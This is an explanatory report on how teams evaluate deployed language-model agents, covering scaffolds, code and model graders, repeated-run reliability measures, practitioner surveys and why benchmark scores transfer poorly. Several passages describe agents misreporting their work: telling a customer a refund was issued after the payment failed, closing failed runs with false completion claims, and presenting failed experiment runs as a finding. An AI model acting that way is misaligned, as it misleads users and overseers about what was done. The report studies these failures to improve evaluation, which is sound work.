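# How deployment teams evaluate language model agents in practice

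## What does it mean to evaluate a deployed agent?

A language model agent is software in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools along the way. It might look up an order, read the result and choose the next step, continuing until it treats the task as finished. Companies already use agents to help customers, write code, prepare requests for insurance approval and investigate failing servers. Evaluating an agent means finding out how well it does such work. Once real users depend on an agent, the team that runs it usually does the evaluating, and cares more about whether it handles those users' requests correctly than about how it ranks against other agents.

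### The model and its scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. Software called the scaffold, or harness, turns that text into actions. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The scaffold also controls much that a user never sees. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists what text the model receives at each step, how tool calls run, how the software parses the model's output, whether it retries a failed call, when it summarizes a long history, and when it stops.

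In an extreme case, an agent's score comes almost entirely from its scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents fetch and clean trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, paged through the data and submitted the result. With this scaffold, Kimi and Claude, models from different developers, both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

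It is less clear how much the scaffold matters in ordinary cases. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic develops alongside its models. On *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Zhang and colleagues moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 by changing only the scaffold. That is a difference of four tasks out of fifteen, each run once, and chance alone could account for about half of it. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task, across three open-weight models, three scaffolds and 642 tasks. The scaffold did affect cost, since one model used twice as many tokens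 (the chunks of text that providers charge for) per solved task under one scaffold as under another. Perhaps using a scaffold built for a particular model makes more difference than switching between general-purpose ones.

A team that runs an agent can mostly stay out of this dispute, because it ships one model in one scaffold and wants to know how the pair performs. The pair's performance is also easier to measure than the model's alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well benchmark rankings would hold up under a fresh draw of similar test conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of fixed model-and-scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating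 the scaffold and model together. Changing the model or rewriting the prompt therefore creates a new agent, which earlier results don't describe.

### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical retailer has a refund agent that handles 10,000 requests a week. The agent could use the same tools as the simulated support desk that Mohammadi (2026) built for testing in *trajectory-judge*. That desk's written procedure requires the agent to identify the customer and find the order, then consult the policy that covers the item. The agent may issue a refund only after an eligibility check has passed, and the refund must equal the authorized amount. It must send ineligible cases to a person, and its reply may claim only what the tool results support.

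A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The trace, which is the full record of the run, might look like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | get_customer | identity confirmed |
| 2 | lookup_order | kettle, $64, delivered six days ago |
| 3 | get_policy | damaged items: full refund within 30 days |
| 4 | check_eligibility | eligible for $64 |
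| 5 | issue_refund ($64) | error: card on file has expired |
| 6 | reply | "Your refund of $64 has been issued." |

The run goes as expected until step 5, when the payment fails and the model writes the sentence that normally closes a refund conversation. The scaffold doesn't check that sentence against the payment records, so the customer receives the message. The outcome, meaning the state of the world after the run, is that no money has moved. The same outcome can occur without an error message. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "phantom execution" for runs in which the customer confirms an action and the agent never issues the tool call.

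This is a common way for agents to fail, at least in simulation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published runs on the successor to τ-bench, by models from eight families. The agent closed by claiming it had completed the action in 47% of failed runs in retail tasks, 45% in airline tasks, and 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Across models, the share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Only 895 of the 4,029 retail runs failed, so about one retail run in ten ended with a false claim. Stronger models have come out since. Runs were also labeled by the wording of the last message and a wrong final database, so the count probably includes some where the agent did pay a refund but got the amount wrong.

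An agent can also reach the right outcome by a faulty process. Suppose the agent skips step 4, the card works, and the customer receives the $64 that the policy entitles them to. The reply is true and the outcome is right, but the agent paid out without checking eligibility, and next time the order may belong to someone else. Only the trace shows the problem. Mohammadi deliberately made the test environment permissive enough for this to happen, reasoning that a real payment system would also pay a refund whose eligibility nobody had checked.

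### Code, models and people as graders

Whatever scores a run is a grader, and it can be a piece of code, another language model, or a person.

In the kettle case, a few lines of code can search the payment records for a $64 refund against that order. The check costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and would catch the false message. But code checks only what someone specified, exactly as they specified it. Anthropic describes a grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, that rejected 96.12 because the specified answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed this and other faults and loosened the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Errors in the agent's favour are harder to notice. The original grader on the trade-records benchmark of Zhang and colleagues gave invented records a score of 0.987, the same as the correct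 records, because it graded the form of the submission and the agent's own account of it.

Code is also poor at judging whether a reply explained the refund clearly or whether the agent treated an angry customer decently. To assess these qualities, a team can write criteria and have a second language model, called a model judge, score the trace against them. A model judge can handle free text and cases that nobody anticipated, but it costs more per run than code and can return different verdicts on the same trace. The team also has to compare its verdicts with human ones before relying on it. The judge can assess only the text it is given, so if it receives just the customer's request and the agent's reply, it cannot tell whether the agent ran the eligibility check.

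Teams still calibrate every other evaluation method against the judgment of people who know the job, but human review is slow. If a reviewer needs three minutes per trace, reading all 10,000 requests takes 500 hours a week, the work of twelve or thirteen full-time staff. Reviewing every request would largely defeat the purpose of having the agent.

So teams combine code, model judges and human graders. Anthropic recommends code where possible, model judges where code falls short, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. Its worked example is a refund. Code confirms that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, and a model judge scores empathy and clarity. In the same guide, Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. For the retailer, this advice seems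 right about most steps but wrong about one. The agent can read the policy before or after looking up the order, but company policy requires it to confirm eligibility before payment, so a grader should enforce that sequence.

### Before release and on live traffic

Teams use these graders in two settings. LangChain's *LangSmith Evaluation*, the documentation for a widely used monitoring tool, distinguishes offline evaluation, which uses prepared datasets during development, from online evaluation, which uses real interactions as they happen. For offline evaluation, the retailer might keep two hundred refund requests, a copy of the order database, and the correct result for each request. The team can rerun the whole set after every change without exposing customers to a bad version. But if the requests look little like the ones customers send, the results can give the team false confidence.

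Online evaluation uses real requests, including unusual ones, but they come without correct answers to compare against. LangChain's *evaluation concepts* explains that online graders therefore look for anomalies and falling quality. The lack of correct answers matters less for some questions than for others. Code can check on live traffic whether every "refund issued" message has a matching payment, because the retailer's systems already contain both. Judging whether the customer deserved the refund may need a person to look at a photograph of the product. Online evaluation also detects problems only after customers have experienced them.

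### Why one run proves little

One correct offline run of the kettle request is weak evidence, because the agent may respond differently to the same request next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two randomness settings, ten times each, on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. Between the best and worst of ten identical repeats, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the models' sampling randomness to zero did not remove the spread, since rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce small differences. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then took different approaches.

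This problem persists in newer and larger models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by running each one five times on every task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a great deal from the older models to the newer ones. Reliability, which the paper defines to include giving the same result on repeated attempts, rose moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on general research tasks.

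Two measures make the point precise. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with customer service in mind, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 is relevant to a programming team that can generate three solutions, run the tests and keep one that works. Pass^3 is more relevant to a retailer issuing refunds, which can't choose the best of several attempts and wants three customers with the same cracked kettle to get the same treatment. Small tests can also mislead, because an agent that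 gets one request in four wrong will pass three trial runs in a row about 42% of the time.

The team doesn't know p, so it runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, the estimate of pass^k for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of all k-run selections that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The team has to compute these estimates for each task before averaging over tasks. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4%. Using that average as p gives a pass^5 of 0.5% and a pass@5 of 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

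An overall refund success rate of 75% could likewise mean that each request has a 75% chance of success, or that ordinary refunds always work and the quarter of requests involving, say, gift cards always fail. In the gift-card case, pass^3 is also 75%, and the team can fix most of the problem by sending gift-card orders to a person.

### Deciding on release and checking each refund

People use the word "evaluation" both for deciding whether an agent is good enough to release and for checking a particular output before it takes effect. These two jobs need different evidence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of teams with agents in real use, calls them "production readiness and runtime correctness". People in the teams interviewed did both. Experts validated answers during development, and in live use engineers decided whether to carry out recommendations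 from an agent for server incidents.

A release decision is based on a rate. If offline tests suggest that the refund agent handles 97% of requests correctly, the retailer should expect around 300 mistakes a week and has to decide whether that is acceptable. Identifying the individual mistakes requires a per-output check, which is harder because there is no answer key, the customer may be waiting, and the outcome does not exist yet. A check placed just before the payment can examine eligibility and the amount, but not whether the card will fail. To stop the false "refund issued" message, the scaffold needs another check after the payment attempt and before the reply.

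How good the agent must be on its own depends on whether such checks exist. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when unattended. If a clerk corrects the agent's refund proposals before the retailer pays them, the list of paid refunds reflects the work of both, so a team that wants to know how the agent would do alone has to keep the original proposals.

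## What do surveys and interviews show about current practice?

Few companies publish how they test their agents, so most of what outsiders know comes from asking the people who build them. The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed several hundred practitioners. Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation, 23 (74%) used some form of human checking, often alongside other methods. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Pan and colleagues overstate this result, writing that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation".

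### Twenty interviews and 306 survey responses

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. Two to five researchers interviewed each of the 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes. Fourteen teams had an agent in full production, and six were running pilots with real users. Their agents processed insurance claims, assisted human resources departments, held spoken conversations, analyzed chemical data, migrated old code and diagnosed failing servers. Three quarters of the teams worked at large or well-established companies. The researchers found the first teams through professional contacts and later ones through industry events.

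The researchers circulated a 47-question survey through a summit and an online course at Berkeley, a meetup and social media. They received 306 valid responses, but every question was optional and only 111 people said what stage their agent had reached. The researchers kept the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. The evaluation questions were in a second part, shown only to people who agreed to continue, and 31 of the 86 answered the one about methods. Those 31 are about a tenth of the 306 respondents, and they may be more patient than the rest.

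### What the 74% measures

Respondents could select any methods "currently integrated into your system" that gave them confidence in the quality of its output. Of the 31 respondents, 23 (74%) selected human checks, 16 (52%) selected model-based methods, and 13 (42%) selected rule-based checks, such as code that enforces a company's policy.

Respondents could select several methods and did not have to name the most important one. A team that grades every run with code and has an expert read ten runs a month counts toward the 74% using human checks, even though it does not rely mainly on people. The sample was also small, with 31 respondents, and it was not random. If it had been random, the 95% intervals would run from about 57% to 86% for human checks, 35% to 68% for model-based methods, and 26% to 59% for rules. Pan and colleagues write that human review and model judges "far exceed" rule-based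 methods, but only three more respondents selected model judges than rules.

The categories are also broad. "Manual" covered expert review, checking citations by hand, ratings from crowdworkers, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the agent fail. The model-based group included model judges and other techniques, such as generating multiple answers and comparing them. The paper's 52% figure for model judges is therefore an upper limit on their use in this sample.

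A larger problem is that the survey doesn't separate release testing from live approval. A retailer whose expert grades saved requests before launch would select "expert review", and so would one whose clerk approves each refund before payment, so it is unclear how much of the 74% belongs to each. The phrase "integrated into your system" may have led respondents to think of live approval.

There is one more figure in the survey that might seem to support the headline. About 39% of respondents, or 12 people, combined model-based methods with human checks, and Pan and colleagues take overlaps like this as a sign that teams anchor automated grading in human judgment. But people who chose the two methods independently would overlap about as much:

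expected overlap = 31 × (23/31) × (16/31) ≈ 11.9

Twelve of the 16 respondents who used model-based methods also used human checks (75%), as did 11 of the 15 who did not use model-based methods (73%). Using model-based methods seems to have made no difference to whether a team used human checks.

The interviews are better evidence than the survey that human judgment is central to evaluation. Every interviewed team that used a model judge paired it with human review. Pan and colleagues describe how this worked for an insurance agent and a cloud-operations agent. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones, in case the judge is wrong about those too. One team used no automated grading and adjusted its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback. Human judgment was probably central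 for most of these 20 teams, but nobody has measured whether it is central for 74% of deployed agents.

### Why most of the interviewed teams had no test set

Fifteen of the 20 teams did not use a benchmark, by which Pan and colleagues mean a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. This includes private test sets, such as the retailer's two hundred refund requests with known correct results, as well as published ones. The fifteen teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of live use, and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of the agent and the rest get another. The other five teams had built their own benchmarks. One had experts label answers from scratch, and four used material they already had, such as logs, support tickets and existing software tests.

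Teams gave several reasons for the difficulty. Regulated fields such as insurance have little public data, so a team has to pay experts to create examples, and two teams described months of collecting and labeling data. At a company that sells communication agents, each client had its own tools and local style of dialogue, so a test set for one client was of little use for the next. The company relied on A/B tests and rounds of client feedback instead.

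Teams also learn some outcomes too late for them to be much help. If an agent prepares an insurance request badly, the team may find out only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Coding agents are the main exception, because a team can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

Missing public data makes a test set expensive, and client-specific tools multiply the expense by the number of clients, but a company with enough money can overcome both obstacles. Late outcomes are harder to deal with because an expert can decide today whether an insurance request follows the rules, but can only predict whether the insurer will approve it.

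Lacking a test set was also temporary for some teams. Pan and colleagues list seven teams that relied on expert review while building task-specific sets, so at least two of the fifteen teams without a test set seem to have been building one. Teams working on human resources, infrastructure and analytics all started with a small set of questions and trusted answers, collected real interactions, and had experts add to the set over time.

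A/B tests are of limited use, at least for small deployments. Of the 35 survey respondents who reported how many people used their agent, 43% had only hundreds of users. Splitting a few hundred people into two groups will reveal a new version that is much worse, but not one that makes slightly more mistakes.

Comparing an agent with the process it replaced was also uncommon. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, and 26% said no alternative existed. The rest, about a third, thought there might be one but had not formally compared the two. The old process is sometimes hard to measure. One human resources agent, for example, took over work that employees and several pieces of software had done together. Of the respondents who had made the comparison, 83% (probably ten of twelve) would choose the agent, but all of them were judging systems they had helped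 to build.

### Recording runs is more common than grading them

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on a much larger public survey, which 1,340 people answered between November 18 and December 2, 2025. Of these, 57% had agents in production. LangChain sells the monitoring tool LangSmith, which it advertises at the end of the report, so it benefits if readers conclude that everyone records runs and that more teams ought to evaluate them. The report's findings roughly support both conclusions. LangChain's interest is a reason to be cautious about how the report words its findings, but a weaker reason to doubt the numbers, some of which are unflattering to its customers.

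In the survey, 89% of organizations had some form of observability, meaning software that records what an agent does in use, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among organizations with agents in production, the figures were 94% and 71.5%. More than a quarter of these organizations therefore could not have found a skipped eligibility check by reading their own records.

Formal evaluation was less common. About 52% of organizations ran offline evaluations on test sets, and 37% evaluated live traffic, including 45% of those with agents in production. Nearly 30% did neither, as did 23% of those with agents in production. Just under a quarter of the organizations that evaluated at all did both, so most either tested before release or graded live runs. The gap between recording and evaluating may be smaller than it appears, because an engineer who reads twenty traces every morning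 and fixes whatever seems wrong is evaluating the agent in the ordinary sense, but might well answer "not evaluating" on a survey.

LangChain also reports that 60% used human review and 53% used model judges, but these percentages appear to cover only organizations that run evaluations. If so, the shares of the whole sample are roughly 42% and 38%, well below the figures from Pan and colleagues.

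The two studies also seem to disagree about test sets. Half of LangChain's respondents tested offline, but only a quarter of the interviewed teams had a benchmark. Different definitions could explain much of this gap. A team that replays thirty saved requests after each change and looks over the answers is running an offline evaluation on a test set, but it has no benchmark in Pan and colleagues' sense because nobody wrote down the expected outputs. The samples also differ, since half of LangChain's respondents worked at organizations with fewer than 100 people and 63% worked in technology.

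### Microsoft before agents were common

Teams relied heavily on human checking before agents came into use. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied teams at Microsoft that were adding language model features to existing products, for example to write spreadsheet formulas or draft slides. They interviewed 26 people and emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to code repositories containing language model code. They received 332 responses (below 3%), of which 182 covered the language model questions.

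Manual effort was the most common complaint, reported by 76.6% of respondents. Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as a mistake. One interviewee said the hardest part had been answering "What is a bug?", which had caused many arguments on the team. Another described engineers who expected everything in an evaluation to pass, as in an ordinary software test, and who treated 63 failures as an emergency rather than a measurement of the feature's limits. Nearly half of respondents (46.5%) said their teams chose metrics ad hoc.

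About half of respondents (50.6%) had tried using a language model as a judge, and nearly all of those found it at least somewhat useful. Yet 65.6% agreed that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often took several attempts to separate a real fault from a fluke. These answers are compatible if people use the judge as a first filter, as some interviewed teams did, with a person checking its verdicts afterward. Nahar and colleagues also saw teams using model judges unnecessarily, for example to check whether generated code was syntactically correct, which ordinary software does well.

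Privacy rules often prevented developers from reading what customers typed once a feature was live, which also hindered human evaluation, even where there was money for more reviewers. A quarter of respondents had tried having a model assess the private conversations and report only its assessment. Customers seldom clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so these were little help. Every interviewed team released new versions to a small group first, and 36.7% of survey respondents had used A/B tests. Half reported a significant disparity between their offline and online metrics.

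Side by side, the three surveys look remarkably consistent about model judges:

| | Nahar and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | LangChain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | language model features at one company | deployed agents | agents, in production or planned |
| When | published October 2024 | July to October 2025 | November to December 2025 |
| Human checking | 77% report manual effort | 74% | 60% |
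| Model judges | 51% have tried them | 52%, with other model-based methods | 53% |
| Answers | up to 182 | 31 | up to 1,340, probably only those who evaluate |

In the surveys that covered both, human checking is at least as common as model judging, and a large minority of teams, possibly a majority, use both. The three figures for model judges are all close to 50%, but they measure different quantities, so they don't show that use has stayed at about half since 2024. The Microsoft figure includes people who tried a judge once and gave up on it, and the other two have the problems already described.

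### What surveys from late 2026 add

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. More recent surveys come largely from the trade press and from companies with products to sell, and they cover different questions.

Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports on a November study of 101 US quality and technology leaders by QualiZeal, a software-testing company, and HFS Research. Of the organizations already running AI in production, 37% had no named function accountable for its quality. This figure is more informative than the 15% in the headline, because QualiZeal sells that kind of testing and respondents could interpret "purpose-built" in many ways. The study covered generative AI in general, so many of the systems may not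 have been agents.

*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, October 2026) describes a survey of IT professionals in which 62% used agents to diagnose outages and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. Outage diagnosis should be easier to evaluate than most tasks, because engineers usually learn the true cause within hours or days. If more than half can't measure quality even here, delayed outcomes and missing public data probably don't fully explain why. Some teams may not be recording whether the agent's diagnosis was right.

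In a VentureBeat survey of 157 enterprises, half had released an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer (republished in Machine Learning Times, *The agent evaluation gap*, 2026).

Other teams test a great deal. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users and its own benchmark. They had records of 574 past runs, each with around 520 questions, and running the benchmark so often had become expensive. Teams that build coding agents may also be moving toward more testing. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that these teams were defining evaluations earlier in development. Test sets were absent in 15 of 20 interviews, but these studies show that deployed agents can have them. Neither study shows what the average team does.

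### Who is missing from the samples

All of these studies rely on self-reports, mainly from the people who built the agents. Fewer reports come from the nurses, clerks and engineers who check the output every day and could describe how carefully they read it when they are busy. A team can truthfully report that it uses human review even if the reviewer approves everything within two seconds.

Large technology companies and people who attend agent events are easy to reach and heavily represented. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe. Companies that buy a finished agent and adjust a few settings barely appear, although they may have the least access to its traces and the fewest people able to evaluate it. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, looked beyond companies with dedicated evaluation staff and found practices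 as informal as the "vibe check", in which someone tries the product and decides whether it seems right.

The main results from Pan and colleagues also exclude withdrawn agents, covering only those in production or pilot use, although the questionnaire offered "retired or sunset" as an answer. If agents without a test set failed twice as often and companies shut down the ones that failed, a survey of the remaining agents would still find many teams without test sets, all running agents that work well enough to keep. Learning whether test sets or human reviewers prevent failures would require following a group of agents from launch, including those that companies later abandoned, and recording how each team evaluated its agent.

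## Why do public benchmark scores transfer poorly to a team's own task?

A public benchmark looks like a free substitute for the test set that most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed lacked. Someone else has already written the tasks and graders, and has often run them on the models a team might buy. Suppose the retailer with the refund agent is choosing among three models that score 90%, 85% and 80% on a customer-service leaderboard. The retailer could use these scores to predict the top model's level (it will handle about 90% of refund requests correctly) and its rank (it will do best, whatever the exact rates).

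Either prediction can fail without the other. If the three models handle 60%, 55% and 50% of the retailer's own requests correctly, the leaderboard was badly wrong about level, but the retailer still picked the right model. If they handle 84%, 91% and 79%, the levels were roughly right, but the retailer picked the wrong model. People who complain that benchmarks don't transfer seldom say which failure they mean. There is good evidence that levels transfer badly, but the evidence about rank is thinner and more mixed, and some of it suggests that rankings do transfer.

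### High scores and unfinished work

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and has also tested models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with one attempt per task and no human help. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get.

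The leaders were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that their output met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard.

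So a model can lead the public rankings and still finish none of an organization's tasks to its standard. Epoch's test is a little harder than a random sample of Epoch's own work, because the researchers removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do most of the time. The 65% is also a share of criteria, not of tasks completed.

In the same test, the benchmarks were better at predicting how models ranked. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and the two roughly tied on Epoch's work. Open-weight models, which trail the leaders on Epoch's cybersecurity index, struggled even with well-defined tasks. But with 11 tasks and six models, only large differences would be visible.

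### The Kamiwaza study

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, compared rankings more directly. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, built a benchmark called KAMI from routine office tasks such as extracting text from documents, adding up sales from spreadsheets and querying databases. KAMI fills each of its 19 task templates with 30 random sets of values or data, so a model can't have memorized the answers. The whole suite normally runs eight times, which makes 4,560 attempts per model. Roig tested 35 configurations, mostly open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with some models repeated on different hardware or at lower numerical precision.

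Roig set the results beside two public measures. One was the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The other was an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, which combined ten benchmarks. Some of the contrasts are striking:

| Model | τ²-bench Telecom (%) | Ten-benchmark index | KAMI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 33 | 45 | 88.2 |
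| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no score | 20 (estimate) | 75.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18 | 36 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 23 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35 | 29 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct 2507 | 10 | 37 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32 | 29 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 17 | 10.5 |

Roig concludes from such cases that τ²-bench can't serve even as a rough gauge for routine office tasks, and that the index is unreliable too. The paper gives no correlation, but its tables contain enough to calculate one. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of n models on two lists, where d is the difference between a model's two positions:

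ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It is about 0.06 for the 18 models with τ²-bench scores and about 0.56 for the 24 models with index scores.

The τ²-bench correlation is as weak as Roig says, but the estimate is imprecise. With only 18 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. All 18 scored between 10% and 35%, so chance successes on a few tasks could move a model several places in the ranking.

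The index did better than Roig's conclusion suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B account for two thirds of the squared disagreement, and without them ρ would be about 0.86. Excluding them after seeing the data would not be justified, and they would have mattered to a buyer because they were among the four best of the 24 models on KAMI but near the bottom of the index. Still, the index ranked the best and worst models correctly. An average over many benchmarks may be a better guide to rank than a single benchmark chosen because it sounds similar to the team's task.

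KAMI is itself a proxy for real work, since none of its 19 templates is a job that a company has given to an agent. Kamiwaza also wants the benchmark to become an industry standard. The models tested were mostly small, and all are now more than a year old. The study can't show whether public rankings of the strongest current models hold on private tasks.

### Different tasks, tools and policies

The simplest reason is that the benchmark doesn't include the team's task. KAMI's detailed results show how much this can matter, even between similar office tasks. On the three spreadsheet templates, Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode off succeeded in 1 of 720 attempts, while Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 387. On one of the database templates, Qwen3 14B succeeded in all 240 attempts and Maverick in 131. A team whose agent ran only that kind of query should prefer Qwen3 14B, even though its overall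 score is much lower.

Small changes to the tools matter too. Roig took a database question that models often failed, gave one column a more obvious name, and advised the model to inspect the database's structure first. The average rose from 19.6 to 29.3 correct answers out of 30. Similar hints on a harder question had mixed effects. In one set of runs, the best model's success rate fell from 72% to 56% while its predecessor's rose from 46% to 55%, which cut the gap between them from 26 points to one.

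Companies also have policies and habits that no public benchmark contains. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) is a benchmark built from the files and requests that employees of an AI startup gave the company's agent between March and May 2026. Agents scored lower on marketing and finance tasks than on most others. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend more on company-specific conventions, which are rare in public data.

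Benchmarks that imitate paid work come closer, but their tasks are still tidier than real ones. According to Epoch AI, bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents, each with a prompt, a set of files and a scoring guide, and the tasks then went through multiple rounds of review. The files realistically include plenty of irrelevant material. But a retailer's refund agent receives complaints that customers wrote themselves and that nobody has checked for completeness.

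### A different scaffold

*EnterpriseClawBench* also measures how models perform in different scaffolds. Zhong and colleagues recovered 5,291 candidate tasks from the startup's records and kept the 852 that they could reproduce in isolation. They tested 32 combinations of scaffold and model on 120 hand-checked tasks. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three scaffolds but 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. Based on the traces, the score was probably lower because Hermes interrupted the way Claude models tend to work, which is to explore the workspace, run scripts and repair their mistakes over several steps. Hermes often stopped these actions for an approval check, passed the blocked work to a subtask, or cut off a long record before the agent had written its file, so some runs ended with nothing in the output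 folder.

These results may help explain why other studies disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Three of the four scaffolds made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6's score, but one cut it by more than a quarter by interfering with how the model works. A study that used only the other three would have found that scaffolds hardly matter.

The drop affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as well, so a leaderboard compiled in a different scaffold could lead a Hermes user to choose the wrong model. Cautious companies also add approval checks before letting an agent handle payments. If the retailer's scaffold stops the agent at each refund, a score from an unrestricted scaffold was measured on a rather different agent.

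The scores call for some caution because Sonnet 4.6 was both the main judge and one of the models tested. Its scores for visual output correlated slightly negatively with human scores on a sample of 24. For text, the correlation was 0.79. The Hermes result is probably more reliable than the small differences at the top of the table, because identifying a missing file doesn't depend on the judge's taste.

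### Graders that accept what users would reject

A benchmark's grader checks the part of a job that its designers could automate. In programming, this usually means running tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured what tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people had reported in open-source projects. An agent changes the code to fix a problem, and the grader runs tests on the result.

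METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers didn't know which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a maintainer's verdict is a noisy measure. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment would have removed the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions if the agents' passing changes had been as acceptable as the human ones, but it only reduced the average gap from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

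Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's coding standards, and another maintainer might have accepted those. Other rejections were more serious because the change broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. When METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the adjusted results were much the same.

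Maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents, but each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting would close some of it. For a deployment team, this means that the share of fixes that pass tests is likely to overstate the share that a project can use without further work.

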